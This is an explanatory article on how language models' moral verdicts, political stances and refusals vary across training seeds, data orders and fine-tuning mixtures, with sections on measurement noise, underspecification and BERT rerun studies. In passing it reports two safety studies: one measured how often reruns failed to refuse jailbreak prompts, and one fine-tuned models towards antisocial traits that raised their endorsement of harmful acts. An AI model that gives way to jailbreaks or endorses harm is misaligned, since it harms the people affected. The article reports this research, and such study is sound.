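# How much language models' moral judgments vary with the random seed and the fine-tuning data

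## What can differ between two training runs, and what counts as a moral output

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. It computes its answers using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set from examples during training. Developers make many training choices for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as which random number to start from, what order to present the examples in and how much of each dataset to include. Research on training variation measures how much the trained model's answers to moral questions change when those choices change.

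Suppose a developer trains a model twice on the same data with the same settings, and both copies get the same test scores. A user asks each copy whether a nurse should tell a son where his dying father is, when the father has asked her not to. One copy answers yes and the other no. The dilemma is imaginary, but it is ordinary for two copies with similar scores to differ. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) reports benchmark results for two branches of a 2-billion-parameter model that differ only in the random seed used to shuffle the training data. Their averages are 49.49 and 49.55, yet one branch did better on general and professional knowledge and the other on mathematics and code. Those benchmarks test ability, but nearly equal averages would also hide a difference in moral judgments, such as the one about the nurse.

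Researchers call this condition underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can return many models that score equally on held-out test data but behave differently elsewhere. If the two copies disagree about the nurse, the data and the method did not determine the answer. Anyone who treats a model's verdict as a product of its training data therefore needs to know how much its moral and value-laden answers change when only the morally irrelevant choices change. The verdict is good evidence about the data and the method if a hundred copies would all answer yes. If fifty of them would answer no, chance decided the verdict once, during the developer's training run, and every user gets that same result.

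### Where chance enters the making of a model

A training run executes a training procedure once, in full, and produces one model. For each random choice in the procedure, the software takes the next number in a random-looking sequence, which a generator computes from a single starting number called the seed. A rerun is a second training run with the same data and settings but a different seed.

The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example of the stages of training because the Allen Institute for AI published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes first pretraining the network to predict the next piece of text across about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. The network then trains in a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and in another on long documents. The result is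 a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave as an assistant.

In pretraining, the seed determines the network's random starting weights and the order of the training documents. In *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of fifty pretraining runs, the seed controls both the starting weights and the composition of each batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the weights. When training continues from an existing model, the starting weights are already set, so the seed affects only the shuffling. Shuffling can also change which text the model sees. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reconstructs one such stage for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The seed determines the order of about 12.6 million chunks of text, and the run stops after using 97.1% of them. A run of the same length with another seed would therefore leave out a different set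 of about 3%.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually beginning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good responses, and training raises the probability that the model gives those responses. Here the seed normally sets only the order of the examples. But many researchers lack the computing power to adjust every weight, so they use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, each the product of two thin matrices, A and B. Usually A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the additions have no effect until training begins. The seed then sets the starting values of A as well as the order of the data, as in the LoRA experiments in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026).

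The starting values of the new weights and the order of the training examples both affect results, at least in older and smaller models. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT hundreds of times on each of four datasets, changing only the seeds. The two factors contributed about equally to the variation in test scores.

Preference optimization usually comes next. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using the model from before this stage as the baseline. The pairs already exist when training starts, so the seed again controls little more than their order. An older method first trains a separate reward model on human preferences, then uses its scores to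 train the language model.

Reinforcement learning, the last stage in the Olmo 3 sequence, adds another source of randomness because the model generates its own training material. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form, the model produces several answers to a prompt and each answer gets a score. Training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. The seed affects which answers the model produces, and an answer it never produces cannot be rewarded. One lucky early sample can also change what the model tends to produce next, and therefore what it learns from later.

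*Why2Speak* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. It repeats reinforcement learning with three seeds for each of two reward schemes. Under the scheme that rewarded accuracy, the study's measure of behavioural dependence was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A researcher with only one run could have reported an effect in either direction. The measure does not concern morals, but GRPO and related algorithms work the same way whatever the reward is for.

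Developers know about this variation and make use of it. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open post-training recipe, notes that SFT results vary noticeably with the seed. Its developers trained with several seeds and kept the best single run at each model size. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran the 100-billion-token stage twice in parallel and merged the resulting models. In post-training they ran each stage several times, mostly to find good settings. A released model is therefore often the best of several runs or a merge of them. The Tulu 3 developers chose runs by average benchmark performance, so any difference in how the runs would have answered the nurse's dilemma played no part in the choice.

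### Why the same seed does not guarantee the same model

Recording the seed is usually not enough to reproduce a model, because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 up to 101. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that graphics processors split such sums across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in an order that depends on the hardware. They also note that processors from different makers draw different random numbers from the same seed.

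Even on a single type of machine, the order of addition can change between runs, because parallel calculations add their results in whatever order they finish. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a large Chinese model, was trained with low-level routines rewritten to keep the order constant, mainly so that its developers could trace faults. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model whose every step anyone can reproduce bit for bit, even on other hardware, with some loss of speed.

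Even a discrepancy in the last digit can affect training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, though this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Morin and Willetts (2020) had already measured the variation between runs of image classifiers in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.027 across runs with different seeds, and still 0.02 when they fixed the seeds.

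The best evidence on language models concerns refusals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter base model twice with the same seed. They gave all the models in the study the same safety training and recorded how often each one failed to refuse each of about 3,200 prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Failure rates correlated at 0.814 between models with different pretraining seeds. Using the same pretraining seed raised the correlation only to 0.844. The correlation was 0.985 between models that shared a base model and differed only in their post-training seed.

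This test used only one seed, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. Still, the gap between 0.844 and 0.985 is wide, and it fits what Kwok and colleagues found about early sensitivity. Pretraining starts from random weights, when small disturbances grow, whereas post-training starts from a network that has already settled. In experiments on values, changing the seed is therefore best understood as training another model by the same recipe, with some of the difference between runs coming from the machine rather than the seed. Perfect reproducibility would not make a verdict less arbitrary, because a developer with bit-exact software would get the same answer about the nurse every time with one seed but might get the opposite answer with another.

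### Seed, order and mixture

Experiments on this subject change one of three easily confused things. Some change only the seed. Others change the order of the examples, which the seed usually also controls, or the order of whole training stages, which a developer chooses. The rest change the data mixture, which is the set of datasets or opinions in the training corpus and their proportions.

A new seed or data order leaves the content of the training data unchanged, apart from small exceptions such as the unread 3% of OLMo 2's chunks. If a model's answer flips after such a change, the content of the data cannot be the reason. A new mixture gives the model different things to learn, so a flipped answer may be a sensible response to them. For example, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans,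 such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built eleven training corpora in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples. A model that leans further towards one group as that group's share rises is learning from its data as it should.

In practice the categories overlap. Liu and colleagues also compared SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO with SFT followed by GRPO and then DPO. The models exaggerated the majority opinion in the corpus much more when DPO came last, and they conclude that the order of the stages matters. But in that comparison only the final stage used the lopsided corpus, and the earlier stages used a balanced one, so reversing the order also changed which method was used on the lopsided data. Shorter sequences, with SFT followed by DPO alone or GRPO alone, differed in the same direction. Much of the apparent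 effect of order may therefore be an effect of the last method.

Chance also affects every comparison of data mixtures, because each mixture requires its own training run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks building new corpora to improve a model's reasoning in Greek and interpreting the differences in its scores. Then they trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than that spread. Their scores measured accuracy, but anyone who changes a dataset, sees a model's politics shift and attributes the shift to the dataset could be making the same mistake.

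### Moral verdicts and other value-laden outputs

A moral verdict is a model's stated judgment of whether an act is right, wrong or permissible, or of which side of a dilemma to choose. An example is a yes or no answer to "Is it wrong to read your partner's messages if you suspect an affair?"

A political stance is a position on a public controversy. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" and classify each response as support, neutral or oppose. They contrast it with a factual question, what the current immigration rate is, which requires no value judgment. Stances and verdicts overlap on some of their topics, such as abortion. But a survey question about policy mixes values with beliefs about the policy's effects, and with party loyalties that a model can pick up from text without any view of right and wrong.

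Other outputs express or depend on values without stating any. A model asked to "Explain how to open my neighbour's front door without a key" either helps or refuses. A model given the same job application under two different names and asked "Should we interview this person?" either treats the two alike or does not. Cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, are not values. But *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied them with the design that research on moral verdicts needs, one that separates the seed, the fine-tuning data and the base model.

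Most of the evidence concerns political stances and these other outputs. Few researchers have retrained a model and then asked it about right and wrong, probably partly because the other outputs are easier to study. Opinion surveys come with human answers to compare against, and a classifier can count thousands of refusals.

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) is one exception on the data side. It uses moral dilemmas, among other tests, to study models fine-tuned towards antisocial traits such as Machiavellianism. After fine-tuning, endorsement of harmful acts that served the greater good but broke a moral rule rose from 49.6% to 71.9%. When the act broke a rule and did not serve the greater good, endorsement rose from 22.3% to 44.3%. Fine-tuning data can therefore change moral verdicts substantially. However, these data were antisocial by design, so the result gives little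 idea of the effect of an ordinary change of dataset, and no idea of the effect of a change of seed.

Figures for stances or refusals may not hold for verdicts. How much verdicts vary must depend a good deal on how evenly balanced the question is for the model. A rerun is unlikely to produce a model that approves of torture for fun, but it could change the verdict in the nurse's case. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support. It tested four finished models by asking them about the same scenarios repeatedly and by altering the scenarios. Verdicts that were inconsistent across repeated questioning were also more likely to flip when the scenario was altered, with correlations between 0.23 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek. Reruns may well disagree about the same kind of scenario, but the study did not retrain any models.

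## How differences between runs are measured and separated from noise

To compare models trained with the same recipe, researchers ask each one the same moral questions and summarise the answers with three main measures: the spread of the models' average scores, the share of questions that two models answer alike, and the correlation between two models' answers. The same models can look similar on one measure and quite different on another. All three measures are also affected by variation unrelated to training, because a single trained model often gives different answers to the same question.

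### Three measures of variation

The simplest measure is the sample standard deviation of an average score across runs. For example, if three runs permit 58, 60 and 62 acts out of 100, the standard deviation is 2. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language model evaluation, calls this "seed noise" when the runs differ in their seeds. It first averages each run's scores over the last few saved copies of the model, so that brief fluctuations at the end of training do not count as differences between runs.

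An average doesn't show which acts a model permits. Suppose two runs each permit 60 of the same 100 acts. If they permit the same 60, they agree on all 100. But they may have as few as 20 permitted acts in common, the minimum possible for two sets of 60 drawn from 100. Each run then permits 40 acts that the other forbids, so they agree on only 20. Item-level agreement can therefore range from 20% to 100% even though the averages are identical.

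Two runs can agree on many judgments by chance. If each run permitted 60 of 100 acts at random and forbade the rest, both would permit about 36 of the same acts and both would forbid about 16, for 52% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing the result by 1 minus chance agreement, the largest value that difference could take. In this example, observed agreement of 76% gives a kappa of (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48, or 0.5.

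Average accuracy can stay stable across seeds while individual answers change. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned two language models on twelve language-understanding tasks, using ten seeds per task, and compared all 45 pairs of runs. On MultiRC, a reading test, the Llama 3.2 3B runs averaged 80.1% correct with a standard deviation of 0.57 points, but two runs gave the same answer to only 86.7% of the items on average. Accuracy barely moved because roughly as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

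Bui and colleagues trained Llama with LoRA and the older RoBERTa-large by adjusting all its weights. Llama's average scores varied less between runs on most tasks, but its runs did not consistently agree more often on individual items. These tasks have correct answers, which makes runs more likely to agree. That may not be true of contested dilemmas, so moral verdicts could well change more often between runs, but the experiment did not test any.

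The third measure, correlation, suits graded answers such as ratings or the probability of saying "wrong". A researcher lists each model's answers to all the questions as an answer profile, then correlates the profiles of two models. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) uses correlation to check whether a questionnaire's language affects the values models profess. Each model's value profile correlated at 0.954 or more across languages.

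Two runs' moral ratings can be highly correlated even when the runs disagree about which acts are permissible. If one run rates five acts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for permissibility and another rates them 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1. But if a rating of 6 or more counts as permission, the runs disagree about the third act. A list of questions that ranges from returning a lost wallet to torture will also produce a high correlation, even between models that disagree about most of the hard cases in the middle.

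### How little three runs reveal

Because training is expensive, studies often use three runs per setting. Three runs can show that results vary, but they give only a very rough estimate of how much.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the uncertainty in their estimated standard deviation can be calculated exactly. If s is the standard deviation estimated from R runs and σ is the true one, then (R − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, 95% of that distribution lies between 0.0506 and 7.38, so the 95% interval for σ is √(2/7.38)s to √(2/0.0506)s, or about 0.52s to 6.3s. The interval narrows to about 0.60s to 2.9s with five runs and 0.69s to 1.8s with ten.

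The three Greek reasoning scores from Kirouane and Petrocheilos have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. By this calculation, the true figure could be anything from 2.3 to 28 points. Comparing the spread of two recipes is even harder, because with three runs of each, one standard deviation must be more than six times the other before the difference passes the usual 5% significance test.

Three runs give only three pairwise measures of item-level agreement, even though each measure draws on hundreds of questions. Each run belongs to two of the pairs, so one odd run would lower two of the three measures.

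### How sampling imitates disagreement

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose a model says "wrong" half the time when asked about some act. If a researcher asks five times and records the majority answer, the result is still a coin toss. Two identical copies of the model will therefore get different recorded verdicts on half of such questions, and asking 501 times instead of five would not change this.

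Majority votes remove most of the sampling noise only when the model strongly favors one answer. If it answers "wrong" 90% of the time, single answers from two identical copies differ in 18% of cases, while majorities of five differ in under 2%. At 70%, the figures are 42% and 27%. Much of the noise therefore remains on questions where the model's answers are nearly evenly split, which are also the questions where reruns are most likely to differ.

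It is better to ask each model the same question twice and use how often its two answers differ as a baseline. If one model answers "wrong" with probability p and the other with probability q, single answers from the two models differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers from the same model differ with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first model and 2q(1 − q) for the second. Subtracting the average of these two self-disagreement rates from the disagreement rate between the models leaves (p − q)², which is zero for identical models even if their answers vary. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the models disagree 50% of the time and their average self-disagreement is 41%, so only 9 percentage points reflect a difference between them.

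Without such a baseline, a researcher can mistake sampling noise for an effect of the seed. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) describes a system for pathology images in which language models put the findings into words and grade them. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.08 across training seeds. When the researchers froze one trained model and repeated only the language-model steps twenty times, the standard deviation was 0.09, so much of the apparent seed variation was sampling noise.

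Kirouane and Petrocheilos used greedy decoding to avoid the problem, so the spread in their scores came from training. The spread was also roughly twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error that they would expect from a test of 1,000 questions. But on moral questions, greedy decoding turns a 51% lean into a firm verdict, so a tiny change in the weights can flip the answer and look like a substantial change in judgment. Rounding differences and unannounced model updates can also alter the output even at temperature 0, so *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends repeated testing even at that setting.

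The choice of questions also adds uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from which questions were sampled. Averaging repeated answers reduces only prediction noise. Comparing two models question by question reduces data noise, because both are tested on the same hard items. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing two separate averages can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Wang studied ability tests, but the same calculations apply to a set of moral dilemmas if the aim is to generalise beyond that set.

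### Correcting a correlation for unreliable answers

Noise also lowers correlations. Two identical models will not correlate perfectly if each gives somewhat different answers every time. Psychologists have long had a correction for this, based on each measurement's reliability, which is the correlation between its results on two separate occasions:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of model A × reliability of model B)

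The observed correlation between two runs' answer profiles is hard to interpret without knowing how reliable each run is. Suppose the correlation is 0.72. If each run has a reliability of 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.90, and the runs differ only modestly. If each has a reliability of 0.72, the corrected correlation is 1.0, which gives no evidence that the runs rank the acts differently. If each has a reliability of 0.95, it is 0.76, so the runs do rank the acts differently. The correction becomes erratic when the reliabilities are low, and can produce values above 1.

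This reasoning can also be used when nobody has reported a reliability, as in the refusal experiment by Chang and colleagues. Models that shared a base model correlated at 0.985. Measurement noise would have lowered that correlation too, so there cannot have been much of it. Models with different pretraining seeds correlated at 0.814, and dividing by 0.985 raises this only to about 0.83, so nearly all of the gap between pretraining runs was real.

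Repeating an identical prompt reveals only some of a model's unreliability, because the model may answer one wording the same way every time and answer an equivalent wording the opposite way. Psychologists call consistency across equivalent versions of a test parallel-forms reliability. For moral questions, a model's parallel-forms reliability is often lower than its consistency when an identical prompt is repeated.

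### How much one finished model varies

Experiments on finished models show how large a difference between reruns must be to exceed the noise. The largest such study of everyday conflicts is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declined to give a verdict.

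| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt, three times) | 3.9% (GPT-4.1) to 13.4% (DeepSeek V3) |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| The model (another developer's) | 22.7% to 36.6% |

Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt thus changed almost as many verdicts as switching between the two most similar models. The comparison is a little unfair, because the tests of prompt structure used a smaller sample with equal numbers of each kind of verdict, which gave it a larger share of verdicts that flip easily. In the full set, over half the verdicts blamed the other party, and these flipped only 8.9% of the time when the stories were edited, against 54.0% for verdicts that no one was at fault.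 Retelling a story in the third person may also change what a reader would reasonably infer. Still, if two reruns disagreed on 10% of these dilemmas, that alone would not show that training had made any difference.

Irrelevant context can also change a model's moral judgments. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral scenarios. In scenarios with a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the rule-following action by more than 30 percentage points on average.

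That figure comes from one small model, whose score also fell after neutral and pleasant passages. Unpleasant passages lowered no model's score by much more than 10 points compared with neutral ones. GPT-4.1 showed no statistically significant shift on the study's two other sets of moral questions. This sensitivity evidently varies a good deal between models, so researchers have to measure it in the models they study.

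Newer models still change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models on twenty dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, and sent some identical prompts to three of them again days or weeks later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 97.5% of the time, but GPT-5.6-Luna did so only 85.6% of the time. Luna's average stance, on a scale from −1 to +1, moved by less than 0.001. Bui and colleagues found a very similar pattern across seeds, with a steady average and about one answer in seven changed, but Luna's answers changed without any retraining.

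Results from models that a company hosts can also change over time. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked the same version of GPT-4o the same trolley question on two dates nine days apart. The share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%, possibly because OpenAI had changed the software around the model. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a 29-point shift in one test of Gemini 3.5 Flash after its researchers re-sent identical prompts. Such shifts seem unusual, since most of that study's repeated prompts gave stable results. Researchers who train their own models can avoid the problem by running fixed weights on their own machines.

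### Why one prompt cannot settle the cause

Himmelreich's trolley results also show that relying on a single wording can mislead. The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini always answered yes. This prompt alone would suggest an 86-point gap in moral judgment. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, GPT-4o answered yes 99% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 100%. Most of GPT-4o's other answers to the original prompt were refusals or evasions, which the request for personal advice seems to have triggered.

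If two reruns of one training recipe produced the same figures, and each model had answered the prompt enough times with its weights fixed, a researcher could fairly say that training had caused the 86-point gap on that prompt. But the researcher could not tell from that prompt whether training had changed the verdict on the lever or only the willingness to answer questions that begin "Should I". Giving both models the same prompt cancels any effect of the wording that they share, but not a difference in how they react to it. With one answer per model, or with hosted models queried on different days, the researcher could not even attribute the gap to training.

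Yes-or-no formats cause similar problems. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, tended to answer "no" both when asked whether it approved of an act and when asked whether it opposed it. A rerun that answered "no" less often would look more permissive on the first question and less permissive on the second. Option labels can also affect answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which used questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, found most models acceptably consistent across rewordings but very inconsistent when the order of the answer options was reversed.

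Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured noise in value surveys by asking twelve models ten questions from an international survey, including whether abortion is justifiable. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across repeated samples to the standard deviation across 30 versions of the prompt, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 valid cases, meaning that noise was larger than the differences between models. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding the two deviations somewhat overstates their combined size. But most of their models came from different developers, and training runs of a single recipe probably differ less, which would raise the ratio.

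One remedy is to average over equivalent prompt formats and answer orders, as *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) does. Another is to drop the fixed answer options, as Huang did by letting models state their decisions in their own words and having a second model classify them. Two classifiers from different model families agreed on 99.3% of the responses.

A study of reruns needs several training runs, several wordings of each dilemma, and repeated answers to each wording. It can then check whether a difference between runs persists across wordings and exceeds the variation in each model's repeated answers to the same wording. Five runs, 200 dilemmas, six wordings and ten repeats make 60,000 short answers, which take little compute to generate compared with training the models.

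## Underspecification: equal test scores, different behaviour on new data

Developers usually judge a trained model on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued that reruns with equal scores on this test are often not interchangeable, because they can behave differently on new data. They retrained image classifiers, medical predictors and language models, mostly changing only the seed, and found this problem, which they called underspecification, in every application. They did not test moral judgments, but their argument gives a reason to expect that reruns will agree on some moral questions and disagree on others.

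### Many models with the same score

The formal definition of underspecification begins with a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. A model's risk is its average loss on examples from some distribution P, here the distribution that produced the training data:

risk of f on P = average of loss(f(x), y) over inputs x and correct answers y drawn from P

A network's architecture can express a large family of models, F, one for each setting of its weights. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the models in F whose risk on P is close to the lowest achievable. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models in F*.

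The held-out test only estimates risk on P, so it cannot distinguish between the members of F*. Which one the developer gets depends on the seed or on some other choice made for convenience. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that all members of F* will give the same answers to users' later questions, since neither training nor testing covers off-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the training data.

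D'Amour and colleagues also describe a better-known kind of failure on new data, which they call structural. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they thought cancerous, so the ink was a useful clue in the training images, and a model had to use it to get the best possible score. A new seed would not help, because every rerun with a top score would also rely on the ink. When a procedure is underspecified, by contrast, only some of the models in F* have a given flaw, though all score equally well.

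Reruns can therefore help show whether a flaw is structural or due to chance, which may affect the remedy. Removing the ink would lower the skin classifier's score on its original test, but a developer can sometimes fix a flaw caused by underspecification without lowering the score, by adding a requirement. In a model that predicted kidney injury from hospital records, reliance on the time of day and the choice of blood tests varied from rerun to rerun. The model predicted just as well after the researchers removed the timestamps from the data.

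### The epidemic example

A small forecasting problem shows how a model can fit its data and still leave the forecast open. The SIR model, a standard tool in epidemiology, divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Let s and i be the susceptible and infected shares of the population, β the transmission rate and γ the recovery rate. Then

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation becomes di/dt ≈ (β − γ)i. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − γ. Early case counts reveal that difference but not β or γ separately. Here are two imaginary diseases with the same growth rate:

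| | Short illness | Long illness |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β, per day | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Recovery rate γ, per day | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Average time infectious (1/γ) | 4 days | 10 days |
| Early growth rate (β − γ) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| People each patient infects at the start (β/γ) | 2 | 3.5 |
| Share infected at the peak | 15% | 36% |

Cases of both diseases double about every 2.8 days at first, so a forecaster with only early counts cannot tell which disease is spreading. The two epidemics start to differ once susceptible people become scarce. Infections stop rising when the susceptible share s has fallen to γ/β. If R = β/γ, the infected share at that moment is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, which is about 15% for the short illness (R = 2) and about 36% for the long one (R = 3.5). A hospital planner would therefore need more than twice as many beds for the long illness.

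D'Amour and colleagues generated artificial case counts from an SIR model of an epidemic, then fitted the same kind of model to the early counts. They used gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains neural networks, and changed only the initial guess for how long people stay infectious. This guess played the same role as a neural network's random seed. The forecasts varied widely, and two fits that matched the early counts equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

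The equations in this simulation were exactly right, so the bad forecasts did not come from a faulty model. More case counts from the same early weeks would not help much, since they would mostly measure the same growth rate again. A clinical study of how long patients stay infectious would determine γ, and β could then be calculated from the growth rate.

### Stress tests

Nobody can list the members of F* for a neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled them by retraining. They checked that the retrained networks had nearly equal held-out scores, then ran stress tests on them, evaluations designed to expose behaviour that the held-out test does not measure.

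They describe three kinds of evaluation. A stratified evaluation splits the ordinary test set into groups, for example by patients' skin type, and compares a model's performance across them. A shifted evaluation uses test data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs with added noise. A contrastive evaluation changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. For a moral question, this might mean swapping the husband and the wife in a story about an affair.

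A spread in stress-test scores can still be due to chance, particularly in a small group. Across ten reruns of a skin-condition classifier, accuracy varied more on some skin types than it did overall. To see how much of this variation could be due to chance, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images and measured the spread again. Chance could easily explain the variation in one group of 437 images (p = 0.29), but less easily in another group of 798 (p = 0.03). The researchers treat both p-values as exploratory.

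### The BERT reruns of 2019 to 2021

The early language experiments used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Researchers fine-tuned it to label text, not to hold conversations, which took so little compute that they could retrain it many times. The results are old and concern grammar and gender stereotypes rather than moral judgments, but they showed how differently reruns with equal test scores can behave on new data.

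McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All the runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the held-out test, and pairs of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average.

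McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second if it contains all the second sentence's words. This often works on the training data, but it fails when subject and object swap places, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66% across the 100 runs and averaged 19%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

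Every run did poorly when the original sentence was passive. Given a sentence such as "The senators were helped by the managers", no run rejected the false conclusion "The senators helped the managers" more than 4% of the time. A researcher with only one run would have seen a low score on passives and probably a low score on swaps, and could not have known that another seed would have helped only with the swaps.

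McCoy and colleagues suggest that many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and that the starting point and the order of examples determine which one training reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues that supports this for the same 100 models. The runs that used grammar and the runs that relied on shared words lay in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights. Some later fine-tuning experiments are evidence against the idea of many equally good solutions.

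McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained BERT and guessed that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by pretraining a larger BERT, with 340 million parameters, five times with different seeds. They fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, for 100 models per task, and measured how strongly the models linked professions with gender.

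In one task, the 100 models rated how similar two sentences were. The researchers had each model compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and took the difference between the two ratings as the model's gender association for doctors. They repeated this for other professions and correlated each model's associations with the percentage of women in those professions in the United States. The models performed similarly on the ordinary test, where their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings, but their correlations with the employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

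The other task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the gender correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across systems of entirely different types, so changing the seed affected this measure about as much as changing the system. Picking the run with the best test score would not have helped a developer avoid stereotypes, because test scores and gender correlations were only weakly related (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08). Models from the same pretraining run also tended to resemble one another, particularly on the pronoun task, so some of the variation arose before fine-tuning.

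Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, extended this to 25 pretraining runs of a smaller BERT, and they reported item-level agreement. All the pairs of models in this table had different fine-tuning seeds:

| Test items | Agreement, same pretraining seed | Agreement, different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence pairs | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS pairs on which the shortcuts fail | 88.3% | 81.9% |

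Changing the pretraining seed lowered agreement by 3.5 percentage points on the ordinary items and 6.4 on the challenge items. Accuracy on the challenge items varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

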